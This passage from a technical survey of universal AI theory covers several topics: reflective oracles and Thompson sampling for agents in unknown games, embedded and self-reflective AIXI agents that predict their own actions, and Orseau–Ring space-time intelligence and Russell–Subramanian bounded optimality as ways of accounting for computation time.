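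In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young added a small random real number to each payoff. Exact ties then have probability zero, so rational players don't randomise, and in matching pennies a predictable player loses. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor reply that their class is countable and doesn't allow arbitrary real numbers as payoffs. The oracle can also adjust the mixture, through the probabilities it fills in, so that two actions have exactly the same value.

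This reply is mathematically sound, but the solution is delicate because the players' randomness depends on exact ties and they all need the same oracle. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify for separate agents. They consider it more reasonable for one agent that predicts itself, and speculate that it might suit members of a common culture.

### Unknown games and Thompson sampling

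If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth is no longer enough. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents that play matching pennies without knowing the game. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. The first agent wins two thirds of the time and could win every time by always playing heads. It never tries this because its prior, like the one described earlier, makes any deviation from its pattern look disastrous. The second agent has a similar prior. Both priors give positive weight to the true environment, but neither agent gets the evidence that would correct its beliefs.

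Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, makes the agents explore. Each agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, then draws again. If an environment in which deviating earns more reward has a weight of 0.1, the agent follows the optimal policy for that environment in about one of ten draws.

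Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents use Thompson sampling over the reflective class, the probability that each is playing an ε-best response approaches 1. This holds for every computable game and every positive ε. The agents need not know the rules, or even that other agents exist. Their policies are limit computable if the oracle is.

The guarantee covers only histories that actually occur, because the agents don't learn what would have happened elsewhere. Like other asymptotic guarantees, it also allows irreversible mistakes. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor note that Thompson sampling needs weights that add up to 1. The weights 2^(−K(ν)) add up to less, so an attempt to draw an environment may never finish. Their theorem therefore requires a prior whose weights add up to 1 and that a program can estimate to any accuracy. A mixture used only for prediction doesn't need this, because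 the oracle can fill in its missing probability.

Reflective oracles give Self-AIXI a suitable class of policies. Kim and Lee use one to give AIQI a suitable class of return predictors, but AIQI must then break ties at random.

### Agents inside the world they predict

In all these models, the agent's own policy is separate from the environment it predicts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, replaces environments with universes, which are programs that generate the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent keeps a single mixture over universes, so its own actions count as evidence about everything else, including other agents.

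This can change how it plays against a copy of itself. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.6 to a universe in which the other player in a prisoner's dilemma always makes the same choice, and 0.4 to one in which the other player cooperates half the time regardless. Both universes predict the agent's own choice equally well, so making the choice doesn't change the weights. With the payoffs in the table above, the expected payoffs are

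Cooperate: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4

Defect: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8

The agent cooperates, following evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it indicates about the world. Causal decision theory considers only what the action causes, so it recommends defecting, which gives a higher reward whatever the other player does.

A simplicity prior favours a universe with two copies of one program over one with two unrelated programs, because the first is shorter to describe. The weight on copies therefore need not be an arbitrary assumption. An agent with an ordinary environment model can also learn to cooperate, but only by giving weight to the false hypothesis that its choice causes the other player's choice.

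Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents reach an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is the best reply to its beliefs and its experience doesn't contradict those beliefs. This result is very weak in unknown games. They also show that any set of deterministic policies can form such an equilibrium under suitable beliefs, for the same reason that the two agents in matching pennies got stuck.

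To give these agents a grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles or their own alternative, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor's oracle answers queries only about the predictions of one universal mixture, whose programs can query the same oracle. Programs that never halt don't add arbitrary probabilities to this mixture. But all agents must share one prior, and each can make only a bounded number of queries per action, which limits how many steps ahead it can plan.

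Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI also predicts both actions and percepts with a single mixture based on a reflective oracle. Like Self-AIXI, it maximises over only the next action. Without the oracle, the agent's own actions would not be lower semicomputable, so it would not be guaranteed to learn to predict them.

One advantage of self-reflective AIXI is that it can learn to account for interference with its actions. Wyeth uses the example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits and makes the robot misbehave. Suppose cleaning such a room is worth 0.8 if the robot acts as planned and 0 otherwise, radiation makes half its attempts fail, and a safe room is worth 0.6. AIXI values the irradiated room at 0.8 and keeps returning to it because it plans its future actions instead of predicting them. Self-reflective AIXI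 learns that it misbehaves there, so it values the room at 0.4 and chooses the safe one.

The same uncertainty can make the agent distrust itself without reason and reject a good plan, as Self-AIXI does in the earlier example with up and down. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in its own future choices acts almost optimally, but has since marked the proof as broken. The single mixture matters less than it may seem, since Wyeth shows that it agrees with the separate mixtures of Self-AIXI up to a constant factor when both use the same reflective oracle. Enough experience can therefore lead either agent to the view that the other has of itself.

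### The cost of thinking

Reflective oracles let unlimited agents predict one another, but they don't account for the time an agent spends computing. AIXI's value is defined over steps of interaction, and the environment waits between steps for as long as the agent needs. AIXItl's values also ignore its own computation time, so they would be no lower if it needed 17 minutes to brake a car.

Wyeth discusses a game by Nate Soares in which thinking has physical effects. A box contains ten prizes and normally gives each agent one. An agent can open the box and take all ten by reversing a hash, which requires an enormous computation. But the box destroys the prizes if it detects heat from that computation. Soares argues that AIXI can't deal with this because it doesn't model itself as running on hardware. Wyeth finds the example unconvincing, since an approximation of AIXI that chooses which computations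 to run can learn from experience that some of them produce heat. But Wyeth doesn't expect AIXI itself to explain how to use limited computation, because an agent with unlimited computing power has no reason to use a calculator or take notes.

#### Space-time embedded intelligence

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a measure of intelligence for agents that the environment itself computes. The agent's program is part of the state of the world. The world runs the program with limited time and memory, and may alter or delete it. The only free choice is which program to start with:

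p\* = argmaxₚ E[Σ γₖ · u(hₖ) | p], over programs p of at most l bits

Here, hₖ is the history of the world up to step k, and u is a utility function that the designer chooses. The expectation uses the designer's probabilities for what happens once p is in the world.

This definition needs no separate penalty for slow computation, because a program that overheats its hardware or misses a deadline produces a history with lower utility. The effects of damage and self-modification are also included in the history's utility.

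The definition is hard to use because the designer must supply probabilities for the physical world that are detailed enough to predict how it will run each program. Taking these from a universal mixture makes the expected utility incomputable again. With a narrow model, the best program may be a fixed list of actions that fails as soon as the model is wrong. Fallenstein and colleagues suggest that reflective agents with unlimited computation could still be useful here, because they help separate the effects of being part of the world from the effects of limited computation.

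#### Bounded optimality

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a more practical standard, bounded optimality, in 1995. A program is bounded optimal if no other program for the same machine achieves a higher expected utility in a given class of environments. The standard applies to the program as a whole, so individual decisions may be far from the best possible.

One of their examples is a mail-sorting machine. Suppose one letter arrives every second (an invented rate) and the machine misses any letter that arrives while it is busy.

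| Program | Time per letter | Sorted correctly | Correct letters per hour | On a machine five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 second | 90% | 3,240 | 3,240 |
| Careful | 5 seconds | 99% | 713 | 3,564 |

The quick program is better on the first machine and the careful one on the second. If computation time were ignored, the careful program would have the higher value on both.

Finding the exact best program for a real machine is usually infeasible because it can depend on small details of the hardware. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, the program does at least as well in all sufficiently complex environments as any program does on the original machine.

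The weaker standard makes it easier to build good programs from parts. Suppose a designer has good programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, but doesn't know when an answer will be due. The machine can run them one after another and keep the latest answer. If the deadline comes after 14 seconds, the programs for 1, 2 and 4 seconds have finished. In general, the last program to finish had more than a quarter of the available time, so a machine four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline.

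But the definition doesn't limit the constant factor, so a program that wastes all but a millionth of its time can still qualify, even though it would be useless on a real machine.

Both standards also require the designer to know the class of environments and their probabilities. If these environments are computable and never end, a computer could in principle evaluate every program of up to l bits before anyone builds the agent, but it could not do so if ξ replaced the known class.
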